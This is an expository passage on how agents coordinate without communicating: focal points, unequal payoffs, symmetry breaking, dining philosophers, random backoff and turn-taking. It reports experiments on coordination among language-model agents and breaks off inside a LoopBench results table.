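Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2024), in *Failing to utilize potentially effective focal points*, found that fame can stop people from coordinating on the odd one out. They offered students in San Diego $5 for choosing the same card as a partner from three cards, two for American presidents and one for a Chinese city. They offered other students $5 for agreeing with a partner on which card an earlier participant had called different. All the students shuffled their cards first, so that partners could not match by choosing the first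 or last card.

| Options | Chose the city to match | Chose the city as the different one | Coordination score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buchanan, Pierce, Tianjin | 64% | 87% | 1.41 |
| Buchanan, Pierce, Shanghai | 74% | 94% | 1.75 |
| Lincoln, Washington, Shanghai | 38% | 92% | 0.98 |
| Lincoln, Washington, Tianjin | 22% | 80% | 1.03 |

When the options were a city and two obscure presidents, most students chose the city. They matched most often when the city was Shanghai, which was both the odd one out and the only famous option. When the presidents were Lincoln and Washington, they matched about as often as by chance. They could easily see that the city was different, but most didn't use that difference to choose. Adding a second or third well-known option can therefore ruin a focal point that every agent can identify.

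### When a match pays one player more

In these experiments, both players gained equally from any given match. In *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited*, Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2008) tested matches that paid one player more than the other. Each player chose X or Y, and a pair who chose differently got nothing. When either match paid both players $5, 76% chose X, so random pairs would match 64% of the time.

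The researchers then made Player 1 slightly better off if both chose Y, and Player 2 slightly better off if both chose X. In these versions, Player 1 defers by choosing X and Player 2 defers by choosing Y. Multiplying the two players' choice rates gives the last three columns.

| Prizes in each match | Player 1 defers | Player 2 defers | Match | Both defer | Both insist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
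| $5 and $5.10 | 78% | 72% | 38% | 56% | 6% |
| $5 and $6 | 33% | 39% | 46% | 13% | 41% |
| $5 and $10 | 36% | 40% | 47% | 14% | 38% |

With a difference of only ten cents, mutual deference was the most common outcome and accounted for nine in ten failures. In Ana and Ben's self-interested equilibrium, nine in ten failures are mutual insistence instead. Once the difference reached a dollar, most players in both roles insisted. Whatever the size of the difference, the pairs coordinated less often than the 50% they would have managed by tossing coins, although they could all have ignored it and chosen X.

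Level-k reasoning can explain this pattern. Suppose a level-0 partner chooses the option that pays them more with probability *p*. With prizes of $5 and $5.10, a level-1 Player 1 expects 5*p* from X and 5.10(1 − *p*) from Y, so X is better if *p* is above 5.10/10.10, or about 0.505. With prizes of $5 and $6, X is better if *p* is above 6/11, or about 0.545. If *p* is between these two thresholds, level-1 players choose the option that pays their partner more when the prizes differ by ten cents, and the option that pays themselves more when they differ by a dollar. Level-2 players do the opposite. A mixture of 70% level-1 and 30% level-2 players comes close to the observed choices in all three unequal games.

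On this account, players defer because they expect their partner to go for the larger prize, not out of kindness. But the explanation requires *p* to fall within a narrow range that the researchers worked out from the same results, so the results don't establish that level-k reasoning produced the pattern, only that it could have.

The researchers also ran an unpaid version, whose instructions appear in Crawford and colleagues' web appendix. Players imagined choosing between Chicago's famous Sears Tower and the AT&T Building across the street. When a match was worth $100 to each player, 90% chose the Sears Tower and the match rate was 82%. When a match was worth $101 to one player and $100 to the other, the match rate fell to 52%. The mismatches were about evenly split between pairs who both chose the building that favored themselves and pairs who both chose the one that favored the other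 player.

The finding that unequal prizes weaken a label has held up better than the finding that a small gap makes players defer. *Coordination games with asymmetric payoffs* (van Elten and Penczynski, 2019) repeated the X and Y games with 142 students in Mannheim and Heidelberg. The match rate fell from 93% with equal prizes to 49% when the prizes were 5 and 5.1 units of play money, and it stayed there as the gap grew. But a majority in both roles insisted at every gap. At the smallest gap, about 31% of pairs would both insist and 20% would both defer. A designer can therefore expect a small conflict of interest to weaken a label, but cannot predict from its size alone whether agents who fail to match will both insist or both defer.

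The German students played in teams of two, and each wrote a message to their teammate explaining what to choose. A computer picked one teammate's final decision at random to count for both, so each had a reason to be persuasive. With equal prizes, 48 of the 56 messages that showed some strategic thought started from the idea that X stands out. With the smallest gap between prizes, only 9 of 92 did, and 70 started from the idea that players are drawn to their own larger prize. One student who proposed giving way at the largest gap added, "I hope they don't think as laterally as we do." If the other team had thought the same way, both would have given way.

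Parravano and Poulsen (2015) found that larger prizes made players more likely to match on a salient label when payoffs were equal, but made no difference when payoffs were unequal.

For Ana and Ben, plan A might stand out because it comes first in the alphabet, but it is also the plan Ana prefers. If Ben is self-interested, he should pick it only if he thinks Ana has more than a 3/4 chance of picking it. If he cares about her payoff as much as his own, he compares the pair's totals. Picking A gives them 5 if Ana picks A and 0 if she picks B, while picking B gives them 2 if she picks A and 5 if she picks B, so he should pick A if he thinks the chance that she will is above 5/8. Goodwill lowers the confidence that the less favoured agent needs before following a focal point, but it doesn't supply that confidence.

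### Do language models notice the same things?

Aharon and colleagues gave the Amsterdam and Nottingham questions to more than 20 language models. For their main comparison, they pooled three Llama models from Meta, two Qwen models from Alibaba and two GPT-oss models from OpenAI, all released in 2024 or 2025. Each model answered each question 90 times, with the options in three random orders.

When simply told to pick an option, the models gave matching answers more often than people did. This shows little skill at coordinating, since people have different tastes and repeated runs of one model tend to produce the same answer. The models' advantage shrank when the task was to guess or coordinate. They did about as well as people on the Amsterdam questions but clearly worse on the Nottingham ones.

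Models usually coordinate better with models from their own family. On the Nottingham questions, the Llama models scored 2.50 among themselves and the Qwen models 2.14, compared with 2.18 for people. The study's summary ranks people above single model families on these questions, which the Llama score contradicts.

Four of the Nottingham questions show where the models and people part ways.

| Options | People favoured | Models tended to choose |
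|---|---|---|
| Friday lunchtime, Monday morning, Saturday night, Sunday night, Wednesday evening | Saturday night | One of two answers |
| Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada, Ontario | Florida | Whichever came first |
| 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981, 2000 | 2000 | Often 1979, the only prime number |
| Win champagne, chocolate, money, nothing, a trophy | Money | Chocolate |

The models' choices may not have been mistakes, because the basic instructions said the partner was another language model. To test whether models could adopt a human point of view, the researchers told them they were from Nottingham and had a human partner from there. The models then chose Saturday night nearly every time, scoring 4.74 out of 5. Across all the questions, this prompt brought the mixed group of models to the human level or above.

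The local hint did not help with Florida and sometimes backfired. GPT-oss-120B, when set to reason at length, often chose 1978 because Nottingham Forest won the football league that year. More reasoning did not generally improve coordination. The model often wrote a long justification and then chose the first option in the list, but an option's position was useless as a cue because the researchers had shuffled the list.

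Another prompt recommended choosing an option entirely different from the rest. The models then nearly always chose Ontario, the only option outside the United States, and scored 2.86 when coordinating, almost the same as people's 2.88. But the people had matched mainly on Florida, so the models and people could still fail to coordinate with each other.

The researchers checked this by pooling people's answers with GPT-oss-120B's. The mixed group's coordination score was lower than that of people alone, by 0.54 on the Amsterdam questions and 0.87 on the Nottingham ones. The prompt about local culture reduced these gaps to 0.09 and 0.49.

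The models did better at a bargaining game in which players can use position as the clue. Each of two players has a square on a nine-by-nine board with discs of different values. Without communicating, each assigns every disc to one player or the other. If they agree about a disc, that player gets its value; if they disagree, both lose a fifth of it. Two players who claim every disc lose 41.6 points between them across the games, and two who give every disc away would lose the same amount. Assigning each disc to the nearer player avoids both failures because it gives the players different roles.

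Aharon and colleagues scored GPT-oss-120B against the recorded choices of 93 students. A student and the model earned about 61 points between them, compared with 51 for two students. A student paired with a program that always followed the nearer-player rule earned 66 or 76, depending on which side the program played. GPT-oss-120B behaved much like that program and did better than the smaller GPT-oss-20B. The students had made their choices for an earlier study, so the result doesn't show how people would play if they knew their partner was a machine.

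In a final test, models predicted where searchers had found 65 missing hikers. The best of the prompts about landmarks and human behaviour reduced the average error by only 11 metres. In the 36 cases where GPT-5.5 judged that the hiker had ended up near a salient feature, it reduced the error by 170 metres, from 2,580 to 2,410. But GPT-5.5 made that judgement after seeing the true location, so a search team could not use it to decide in advance when to rely on the prompt.

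### Testing a focal point before using it

A designer can start by giving each agent the options in a different order, swapping names such as "plan A" and "plan B", and checking whether the agents still match. If they stop matching, they were relying on the order or the names. Relying on these may be acceptable if the system shows every agent the same list and the agents know this, but it will fail if each agent builds its own list.

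Translating the description tests whether the clue depends on the wording. The first option in alphabetical order may not come first in another language, and a meeting point 100 kilometres away is about 62 miles away, which is not a round number. Agents may also receive different summaries of the same task, so rewriting the description in plain English is also a useful test.

It also helps to ask each party separately what stands out, and then which option they would choose to match this partner. The answers can differ. Four in five of Gneezy and Rottenstreich's students could identify Tianjin as different from Lincoln and Washington, but only about one in five chose it to match. The second question should include the real payoffs, since a difference of ten cents can change the answer.

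The designer should then compare answers between the groups, not just within each one. If 90% of the models' answers are Ontario and 90% of the people's are Florida, each group looks well coordinated, but a model's answer will match a person's at most 18% of the time.

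## Fixing roles and order in advance

When agents need to choose different things, one way to coordinate them is to give them different roles, or an agreed order, before they meet. This is a form of symmetry breaking, which is anything that leads agents in identical positions to act differently. Focal points help agents who need to choose the same thing, but here an option that stands out can cause the failure, because all the agents choose it.

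### Why identical agents cannot reliably differ

Two agents with the same information and the same way of reasoning will make the same choice, as Ana and Ben do, unless their reasoning involves randomness. If it does, both have the same probability of choosing any given option, and they will choose differently only some of the time.

If two agents choose independently among *K* options, using the same probabilities, they choose differently with probability at most 1 − 1/*K*. Let *p*ₖ be the probability that each agent picks option *k*. Both pick it with probability *p*ₖ², so the chance that they pick the same option is the sum of these squares over all the options. The probabilities add up to 1, so their average is 1/*K*. An average of squares is never smaller than the square of the average, so the squares average at least 1/*K*² and add up to at least 1/*K*. The agents reach the limit by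 making every option equally likely.

With two options, such as insisting and deferring, this gives the limit of one half that Ana and Ben face. With eight options the limit is 7/8, but repeated choices lower it. If two agents must take eight objects in four rounds without a collision, the limit is 7/8 × 5/6 × 3/4 × 1/2, or about 27%. *Theory of Scene* (Yuan, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a study of language-model agents that cannot communicate, points out that the limit depends only on the number of agents and options. A better model or a better shared prompt cannot raise it. Agents that need to choose the same thing face no such limit, since both can put all their probability on one option.

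Messages alone do not solve the problem either. In 1980, Dana Angluin proved that identical deterministic processors connected in a ring cannot elect exactly one of themselves as leader. *Leader election*, a chapter of lecture notes by the computer scientist James Aspnes, gives the proof. The processors start in the same state and run the same program, so in each round they send and receive the same messages and finish in the same state. If one declares itself leader, all the others do so at the same time. Letting the processors make random choices can produce a single leader, but cannot guarantee one within any fixed time.

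The result applies to any network in which every processor has a counterpart in an identical position. Another chapter, *Leader Election*, gives the star as an exception, because only one processor sits at the centre. Numbering the processors also lets them elect a leader. In a ring, each processor sends its number clockwise and passes on only numbers higher than its own. Only the highest number gets all the way round, and the processor that receives its own number back becomes the leader.

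### Differences that matter only because agents use them

The difference between the agents can be trivial. Maynard Smith and Parker (1976), in *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests*, studied contests between animals over something worth *V* to the winner, where an injury reduces an animal's payoff by *D*, which is more than *V*. Each animal can escalate, or it can display and retreat if the other escalates. They found that if nothing distinguishes the animals, the stable behaviour is to escalate with probability *V*/*D*. If *V* is 10 and *D* is 20, the animals fight one time in four, and each gains 2.5 on average.

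Suppose one animal discovered the item, the other arrived later, and both know which came first. Maynard Smith and Parker call this an uncorrelated asymmetry if it affects neither the value of winning nor the likely result of a fight. It can still settle the contest. If every animal escalates when it came first and retreats when it came second, a latecomer that fought anyway would lose 5 on average, so it does better to retreat. No animal is injured, and one that comes first half the time now averages 5 instead of 2.5.

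The opposite rule, under which discoverers retreat, is equally stable. Maynard Smith and Parker doubt that any real difference is completely uncorrelated, since an owner usually has more to lose. But they argue that a difference can settle a contest even if it doesn't matter in itself. *Zebra Spiders May Use Uncorrelated Asymmetries to Settle Contests* suggests that resident and intruding zebra spiders may settle contests this way.

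A rule that fixes roles in advance lets agents act differently while reasoning in the same way. Lewis's *Convention* (1969) illustrates this with a phone call that cuts out. If the options are "call back" and "wait", the two people must choose differently to reconnect. But if the options are "call back if you made the original call" and "call back if you didn't", they reconnect by choosing the same one. They then act differently because only one of them made the original call.

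They still have to settle on the same rule, and Lewis's answer is precedent. If the original caller has called back in the past, each person expects it to happen again and does their part. Lewis defines a convention as a regularity of this kind, which people follow because they expect others to, and which could have been different. O'Connor, in *Convention for One Thought* (2026), describes this as arguably still the received view in philosophy. A convention does not need an explicit agreement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites David Hume's example of two men in a rowing boat, who keep time without having promised to.

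Suppose Ana is number 1, Ben is number 2, and both know the rule is to pick the favourite of whoever has the lower number. Both pick A because it is Ana's favourite, so she gets 3 and he gets 2. This is an equilibrium, so neither gains by breaking the rule alone.

Ben needs more confidence in the rule than Ana does, as with a focal point that favours her. If both are self-interested, he will follow the rule only if he thinks the chance that she will follow it is above 3/4, while she needs to think the chance that he will is only above 1/4. The designer's most important task is therefore to make sure the agent who gives way knows that the other has learned the rule.

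### Right of way and the dining philosophers

In many countries, drivers at an unmarked junction give way to traffic from the right. When two cars arrive on crossing roads, this rule gives the drivers different roles, even if they are otherwise alike. But if four cars arrive at once, one from each direction, every driver has a car on the right, so they all wait. The rule orders each pair of neighbouring cars, but the four pairs form a loop, so no car is first.

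The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra described the same trap in *Hierarchical Ordering of Sequential Processes*. Five philosophers sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each needs both adjacent forks to eat. If they all pick up the fork on their left at the same time, no forks remain and everyone waits for the neighbour on the right. This is a deadlock, in which every agent waits for another. Lehmann and Rabin (1981) proved in *On the advantages of free choice* that, under natural assumptions, no deterministic program that treats the philosophers alike can rule out deadlock.

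Dijkstra's remedy in *Two starvation-free solutions of a general exclusion problem* is to number the forks in any order and have each philosopher pick up the lower-numbered one first. If the numbers run from 1 to 5 around the table, four philosophers start with the fork on their left, but the one sitting between forks 5 and 1 starts on the right. That philosopher and the neighbour who also needs fork 1 compete for it before either holds a fork. The loser leaves their other fork free, so somebody can eat.

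To prove this in general, suppose a philosopher waits forever for fork number *p*. Whoever holds *p* must also be waiting forever for a higher-numbered fork, because philosophers pick up forks in increasing order. The holder of that fork must be waiting for one with a still higher number, and so on. There are only finitely many forks, so this cannot continue, and nobody can wait forever. The same method works for programs that lock files or database records, provided all the programs use the same numbering.

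Dijkstra thought the solution ugly because the numbering is arbitrary, and accepted it only where delays would be rare and short. A philosopher may hold one fork for a long time while waiting for the other. The same paper gives another method, close to first come, first served. A philosopher who gets hungry notes which neighbours are already hungry or eating, and waits for all of them to finish. No loop can form, because philosophers wait only for those who were there before them. But two neighbours must not make their notes at the same moment, so agents who use arrival time as a tie-breaker also need a rule for simultaneous arrivals. Dijkstra suggests using the numbered order for this brief note-making step.

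### Theory of Scene

Language-model agents often work in teams of copies that may have to make different choices at one moment and the same choice at the next. Yuan and colleagues call this problem the symmetry trap, because randomness that helps copies avoid each other also keeps them from meeting.

DivvyBench is a test built to study this kind of coordination failure. Two agents see the same eight targets, such as coloured balls on a table, and have ten steps to take them all. At each step, both choose a target at the same time, without exchanging messages. They take a competitive target only if exactly one of them chooses it, and a cooperative target only if both do. One agent working alone could take eight competitive targets in eight steps, so a pair that runs out of time on such targets has done worse than a single agent would.

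The researchers first tried calling one agent Leader and the other Follower. At temperature zero, the setting that makes a model's choices least random, the pair never cleared the competitive balls. The names did not determine which balls each agent should take. Both reached for the same ball, collided, reconsidered in the same way and collided again.

Asking each agent to predict the other, an approach known as theory of mind, worked better but was still unreliable. An agent that predicts a copy of itself mostly repeats its own reasoning. If each expects the other to take the red ball, both go for the blue one and collide. If each foresees that too, both go back to red. The predictions were right about 92% of the time for cooperative targets but only about 30% for competitive ones. Seeing the other agent's earlier moves did not make the predictions more accurate.

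Yuan and colleagues instead had each agent work out a division of labour for the whole team and then do its own part. Their prompt takes it through these steps:

1. **State.** The agent describes what is in front of it and what it can do, without guessing at its partner's intentions.
2. **Role gating.** It decides whether the work is already divided. A chef and an assistant with separate stations each have their own part, so the agent gets on with its own. If the agents share the same targets, it has to derive a division.
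3. **Task coupling.** It decides what each target requires. For a joint target, which needs everyone, all the agents take the first one in a common order. They split exclusive targets, which only one agent can take, by role. If the work is a chain of stages, each agent works on the stage that its role covers.
4. **Plan and action.** It applies the matching rule and picks one of the moves open to it.

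The table had four heavy balls that each needed both agents and four light balls that each needed only one. Both agents started with red, the first heavy ball. Once the heavy balls were gone, the Leader took orange, the first light ball, and the Follower took purple, the second.

The table shows the share of trials in which the pair took all eight targets in time. The mixed setting has four targets of each type. The agents had the same Leader and Follower labels under every method.

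| Method | Competitive | Cooperative | Mixed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act on the scene alone | 40.7% | 96.7% | 56.7% | 64.7% |
| Choose what stands out | 47.3% | 42.0% | 50.0% | 46.4% |
| Reject arbitrary conventions | 57.3% | 66.7% | 36.0% | 53.3% |
| Predict the other agent | 72.7% | 86.7% | 54.0% | 71.1% |
| Theory of Scene | 99.3% | 100.0% | 99.3% | 99.6% |

Agents that refused to act on arbitrary conventions did badly, as Lewis's account would suggest, because every solution to a problem like this could have gone the other way.

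Both the labels and the reasoning were necessary. With the Theory of Scene prompt but identical descriptions of the two agents, success on competitive targets at temperature zero was 0.7%. Calling them A0 and A1 raised it to 92.7%, and calling them Leader and Follower raised it to 100%. Without the step about tasks, success in the mixed setting fell to 18%. Dropping the step about roles made little difference on DivvyBench, though it hurt performance on two other tests, where agents shared a natural resource or a kitchen.

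The predicting agents also received the same instructions about roles and tasks. They improved to 88.7% on competitive targets but fell to 68.7% on cooperative ones. They knew the common order but still acted on their separate guesses about each other.

The prompt does not assign particular targets to anyone, but it gives a general rule for splitting a list by role. In Lewis's terms, the researchers supplied a convention. The 99.6% figure is the chance of finishing within ten steps, not of avoiding a collision on any one step. On competitive targets, 15.4% of steps still achieved nothing, so a pair with only one chance to choose would do less well. The results held on four open models with 9 to 35 billion parameters, but the researchers switched off extended reasoning in the main tests, and stronger models that use it might behave differently.

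The prompt also worked for partners that were not exact copies. When two different models both used it, they succeeded at least 98% of the time. When one agent used it and its partner simply acted on the scene, the pair succeeded 97.3% of the time, though more than a third of their steps on competitive targets were wasted.

### When one agent always wins

Under the rule "the lower number's favourite wins", Ana collects 300 over a hundred meetings and Ben collects 200. Ben still does better than he would without a rule, but in a contest for a single prize, the agent who gives way gets nothing. Maynard Smith and Parker assume that each animal is sometimes the discoverer and sometimes the latecomer. An animal that always came second would gain nothing from the rule, and other biologists have argued that ownership cannot serve as an arbitrary tie-breaker where territories last a long time. Dijkstra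 noticed a similar danger in the dining philosophers problem, where two neighbours who keep eating in turn can starve the philosopher between them.

A permanent advantage also gives agents a reason to seek the favoured role. Maynard Smith and Parker observe that if animals settled contests by something like skin colour, natural selection would favour the winning colour. Software agents that could pick their own numbers would have a similar incentive to pick low ones, so someone else should assign the numbers.

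The usual way to make priority fair is to rotate it. Chandy and Misra argue in *The Drinking Philosophers Problem* that resolving a conflict requires a property that distinguishes the winner, and that fairness requires this property to pass from one process to another. In their scheme, according to Adrian Colyer's 2015 summary, a process that has won must later yield to all its neighbours, while the others keep their existing order. Because the winner now ranks below every neighbour, the change cannot create a loop of processes waiting for one another.

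If Ana and Ben take turns, they average 2.5 each, but they have to agree whose turn it is. If they alternate by counting meetings and one of them loses count, they will both defer at one meeting, both insist at the next, and so on, for an average total of 1. Tying the turn to the last successful match is safer. Whoever got their favourite in that match gives way at the next meeting. A failed meeting leaves the turn unchanged, and neither has to keep count.

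### When the rule no longer fits

Suppose that today plan B is worth 9 to Ben instead of 3. Under the rule, both still pick A, for a total of 5, although B would give them 11. Ben would still follow the rule, because if Ana picks A, he gets 2 by joining her and only 1 by holding out. A rule can therefore remain stable after it has stopped being sensible. Maynard Smith and Parker found the same in animal contests, where a "paradoxical" rule that favours the animal with less to gain can be stable. They also showed that a population that began by ignoring the difference in potential gains would evolve towards the sensible rule, but a designer who simply imposes a rule doesn't have that safeguard.

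Ana and Ben could adopt the rule "whoever has more at stake wins", but then each would need to know the other's stakes. Theory of Scene avoids the need for private information by having agents work out the division again at every step from what everyone can see. This lets the agents adapt to changes, but they could also make a mistake each time.

In GovSim, another of Yuan and colleagues' tests, five agents harvest from a pool of 100 units. Whatever they leave doubles, up to a maximum of 100, so they can safely take half each round. Theory of Scene agents usually took 10 each, and the pool lasted 85% of the twelve rounds on average, compared with 32% for the predicting agents. But when the researchers extended the game to 120 rounds, half the runs in one scenario had ended by round 12. After many sensible rounds, the agents would divide the whole pool between them instead of half of it. When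 a single error can't be undone, a fixed cap on each agent's share would be safer than asking the agent to recalculate its share every round.

### When agents read the same rule differently

Suppose you called Lewis yesterday, the line went dead, and you called back. Today Lewis calls you and the line goes dead again. Yesterday's precedent could mean that you call back, in which case you should call now, or that the original caller calls back, in which case Lewis should. Lewis's remedy is to have more precedents, in which different people made the original call, so that only one reading fits them all. A designer can do the same by giving agents worked examples in which they swap roles.

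Even a clear rule can fail when agents get the facts wrong. Maynard Smith and Parker found that fights return when animals have imperfect information about their roles. If Ana and Ben each independently mistake who has the lower number 10% of the time, they match 82% of the time, both insist 9% of the time and both defer 9% of the time, for an average total of 4.28. The rule beats the best they could do by randomising, 3.125, as long as each makes this mistake less than three times in eight.

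The rule "divide the list in order" is incomplete unless everyone knows which order to use. Yuan and colleagues tested this problem by showing the two agents the same targets in different orders and warning them that the orders might differ. Theory of Scene agents often switched to alphabetical order, which both could work out for themselves. When the second agent's list was shuffled, they still succeeded 99.3% of the time on competitive targets and 92% on cooperative ones, but only 80.7% in the mixed setting.

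A default can cover cases where the rule gives no clear answer. "If in doubt, give way" is a poor default for Ana and Ben, because if both are in doubt, they both defer and get nothing. It makes more sense at a road junction, where waiting is better than crashing. A default that names an outcome, such as "if the numbers are missing, choose plan A", works better for Ana and Ben because their choices will still match if both are confused. It can fail if only one of them is confused, so its trigger should be something both can check, such as a blank entry in a shared list.

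## Breaking ties by chance when agents meet again

Agents without agreed roles can still coordinate if they notice a clash and get another try. But if both concede after every clash, they may keep clashing. Suppose Ana and Ben both insist at first, so that Ana has plan A and Ben has plan B. Each sees the problem and switches to the other's plan. Ana now has B and Ben has A, which is mutual deference. They both switch again and return to their original plans. If this continues, their total payoff alternates between 2 and 0, an average of 1 per round. If both always insisted, they would get 2 per round.

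Unsynchronized concessions make the agents swap positions instead of meeting, because nobody has arranged who moves when. The result is a livelock, endless activity that makes no progress. Pedestrians are also in a livelock when they keep stepping the same way to let each other pass. *The Optimal Way to Play the Most Difficult Repeated Coordination Games* (Kuusisto and Rönnholm, 2021) gives a humorous name for the pedestrians' situation, the "pavement tango".

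### Switching only some of the time

The loop breaks if one agent switches while the other stays. If each agent switches after a clash with probability *q*, independently of the other, the chance that exactly one switches is 2*q*(1 − *q*) in each round. The clash therefore takes an average of 1/[2*q*(1 − *q*)] rounds to end.

| Chance of switching (*q*) | Chance that the clash ends each round | Average rounds to end it |
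|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | Never ends |
| 90% or 10% | 18% | 5.6 |
| 70% or 30% | 42% | 2.4 |
| 50% | 50% | 2 |

Agents resolve a clash fastest when each yields with probability one half in every round. The chance that the clash survives ten more rounds is then less than one in a thousand. Agents that almost always yield do as badly as agents that almost never yield.

When two players must match on one of two interchangeable options and both see every past choice, they can choose at random in the first round, then stay or switch with equal probability until they match. This takes two rounds on average, counting the first, and Kuusisto and Rönnholm prove that no method beats it. No rule that treats the players and options alike can guarantee a match within a fixed number of rounds.

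Surprisingly, adding a third option helps. Suppose the options are red, blue and green, and the first player picks red while the second picks blue. Both can see that green is the only colour nobody chose, so both can pick it next. They match in the first round a third of the time and otherwise in the second, for an average of 1⅔ rounds. With five options, avoiding every colour already tried produces a match in at most three rounds. With an even number of options, this method doesn't guarantee a match, because the players can run out of untried ones. A designer with two equally good meeting places might therefore add a third, provided both agents know the rule.

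Agents also need to know that they clashed. A failed connection might mean that two programs are on incompatible platforms, or that the network dropped a message. Ballard and Boosey, in *Dynamic coordination with switching costs*, model players who face this uncertainty and lose some payoff when they switch platforms. The players stay put while they are optimistic that their platforms are compatible. Otherwise they choose at random whether to switch, and they are more likely to switch when this loss is small or when compatible platforms rarely fail to connect.

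### Waiting a random time

Random waiting makes ties rarer. After a clash, each agent picks one of *n* time slots at random. The agent with the earlier slot switches, and the other sees this and stays put. They fail only if they pick the same slot, which happens with probability 1/*n*. Two slots do no better than tossing coins, but 16 slots cut the chance of a tie to about 6%. Adding slots also lengthens the wait. With 16 slots, the earlier agent moves in about the sixth on average. Each slot must also be long enough for one agent to notice the other's move.

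Chance is unnecessary if something else ensures that only one agent revises at a time. If Ana checks first, she sees the clash and switches to B. Ben then checks and finds nothing to fix. It doesn't matter who goes first, as long as the second agent looks after the first has moved. If both look before either moves, they can swap again.

Ethernet, the standard technology for wired local networks, originally connected many computers to one shared cable. Two computers that transmitted at once garbled each other's messages. Each then waited a random number of time slots before trying again, because they would have collided again if both had retried immediately. After a message's first collision, the computer chose 0 or 1; after the second, from 0 to 3; after the third, from 0 to 7. The range kept doubling until it reached 0 to 1,023, and the computer gave up after 16 failed attempts.

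For two computers that start together, the chance of a tie is 1/2 on the first retry, 1/4 on the second and 1/8 on the third, so all three fail only once in 64 times. Doubling the range of possible waits also works when the number of competing computers is unknown, because two computers usually get through after a short wait and the retries of a larger group soon spread out. Modern wired networks rarely share a cable in this way, but Wi-Fi devices still use random waits.

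The scheme can favour whoever has just won, because a computer that gets through goes back to the shortest range for its next message. If that message collides with the one the loser is still trying to send, the previous winner chooses 0 or 1, while the loser chooses from 0 to 3. The previous winner then goes first five times in eight, the loser goes first once in eight, and they tie twice in eight.

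### When exactly one of many must act

Sometimes a whole group sees a job that exactly one member should do. If each of *n* agents acts with probability *p*, any particular agent acts alone with probability *p*(1 − *p*)^(*n* − 1). There are *n* agents, so the group succeeds with probability *np*(1 − *p*)^(*n* − 1).

The derivative of this expression with respect to *p* is *n*(1 − *p*)^(*n* − 2)(1 − *np*). It is positive when *p* is below 1/*n* and negative above it, so the group does best at *p* = 1/*n*, where one agent acts on average. The success rate is then (1 − 1/*n*)^(*n* − 1).

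| Agents | Each acts with probability | Exactly one acts | Nobody acts | Several act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/2 | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| 3 | 1/3 | 44% | 30% | 26% |
| 10 | 1/10 | 39% | 35% | 26% |
| 100 | 1/100 | 37% | 37% | 26% |

As the group grows, the success rate falls towards 1/*e*, or about 36.8%. Even a very large group that can keep trying therefore needs fewer than three rounds on average. But the agents must know roughly how many of them there are. If ten agents each acted half the time, the right rate for a pair, they would succeed in only about 1% of rounds.

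### Keeping a lucky match

Crawford and Haller (1990), in *Learning How to Cooperate*, show how players in a repeated game can treat a chance match as a precedent and use it as a focal point in later rounds. When players have two options that they cannot tell apart by name, they choose at random until they match. They can then repeat those choices or alternate between the two matching pairs. In some of the paper's examples, players choose an inferior option early on in the hope of creating a useful precedent.

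Goyal and Janssen (1996) point out in *Can We Rationally Learn to Coordinate?* that choosing between repeating and alternating is itself a coordination problem. Suppose two players first match on A. If one keeps choosing A while the other alternates, they fail to match in every second round. A longer run of matches narrows the possibilities, but it always fits more than one rule for what comes next. Goyal and Janssen conclude that rational players need some existing convention before they can learn a new one. This is a serious objection to the idea that rationality alone produces conventions, but it is less of a problem for a designer, who can tell the agents to repeat or to take turns.

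When the agents prefer different outcomes, that instruction also affects how quickly they find their first match. For example, two players might repeatedly choose whether to claim a single prize, where each round pays 1 to a lone claimant and nothing to either player if both claim or both yield. If the first lone claimant keeps the prize in every later round, the player who yields first never gets anything. In the steady equilibrium where both players behave alike, both therefore claim every round and never match.

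Ana and Ben's stakes are less extreme, because the one who gives way still gets 2. Suppose they are self-interested and each meeting has a 90% chance of leading to another, so they expect ten meetings in all. Until they first match, they play the equilibrium in which both insist with the same probability.

| After the first match | Each insists before it | Chance of a first match per round | Expected payoff each |
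|---|---|---|---|
| They keep the same plan | 91% | 16% | 19.8 |
| They take turns | 61% | 48% | 23.2 |

If the first winner keeps winning, the agents use up all the gain fighting over who wins first. Either agent would have done slightly better by giving way from the start and getting 20. If they take turns instead, the first win is worth little, so they settle quickly and each gets close to the 25 that perfect turn-taking would bring. If they cared about each other's payoff as much as their own, they would have no reason to hold out under either rule.

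Kuzmics, Palfrey and Rogers (2012), in *Symmetric play in repeated allocation games*, prove a general version for games in which each player must claim a different prize. Among equilibria in which everyone follows the same strategy, only those that end up sharing the prizes equally approach full efficiency as players become more patient. Unequal shares cause wasteful delay, and extra patience does not help because players also hold out for longer. Fairness is therefore useful even to players who do not value it for itself.

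Simple alternation slightly favours whoever goes first, since that player always gets the better prize one round earlier. A fairer order gives each turn to whoever is behind, counting earlier payoffs as worth slightly more. It runs Ana, Ben, Ben, Ana, Ben, Ana, Ana, Ben, and never settles into a repeating cycle. In Kuzmics and colleagues' laboratory experiments, groups of two and three almost always used the easier method of rotating the prizes instead. Before their first match, they mixed their choices at close to even odds.

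### Language models and turn-taking

Language models were poor at taking turns in an early test. In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, play ten rounds of a battle of the sexes. If both players chose the same option, the one who preferred it got 10 points and the other got 7. If they chose different options, neither got any points. GPT-4's partner was a simple program that alternated between the two options, starting with GPT-4's favourite.

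GPT-4 chose its own favourite every time, so it matched its partner in only half the rounds and averaged 5 points instead of the 8.5 it would have earned by alternating. Yet when also asked to predict the partner's next move, it did so correctly from the fifth round on. Asking for the prediction before the choice made GPT-4 start alternating at about the same round. In an experiment with 195 people, those who played against GPT-4 prompted this way matched more often and scored higher than those who played against ordinary GPT-4.

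An alternating program is easy to coordinate with because its moves don't depend on what the model does. Copies of a model that all react to one another can fall into Ana and Ben's loop. *LoopBench* (Parsaee, Talebirad and colleagues, 2025) tests for this by arranging 3, 5 or 11 agents in a ring and having each choose one of two colours, trying to differ from its neighbours. With an odd number of agents, at least one pair of neighbours must share a colour, so the aim is a single clash. If all the agents start with the same colour and switch together, every pair clashes in every round.

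Each agent saw its own history and its neighbours', and kept private notes from one round to the next. The researchers ran each set-up five times, for 15 rounds each time. On their main score, 100 means a group had only one clash throughout, and 0 means it did no better than its starting position.

| Agents | Ring of 3 | Ring of 5 | Ring of 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3, an OpenAI reasoning model | 72.5 | 57.5 | 69.9 |
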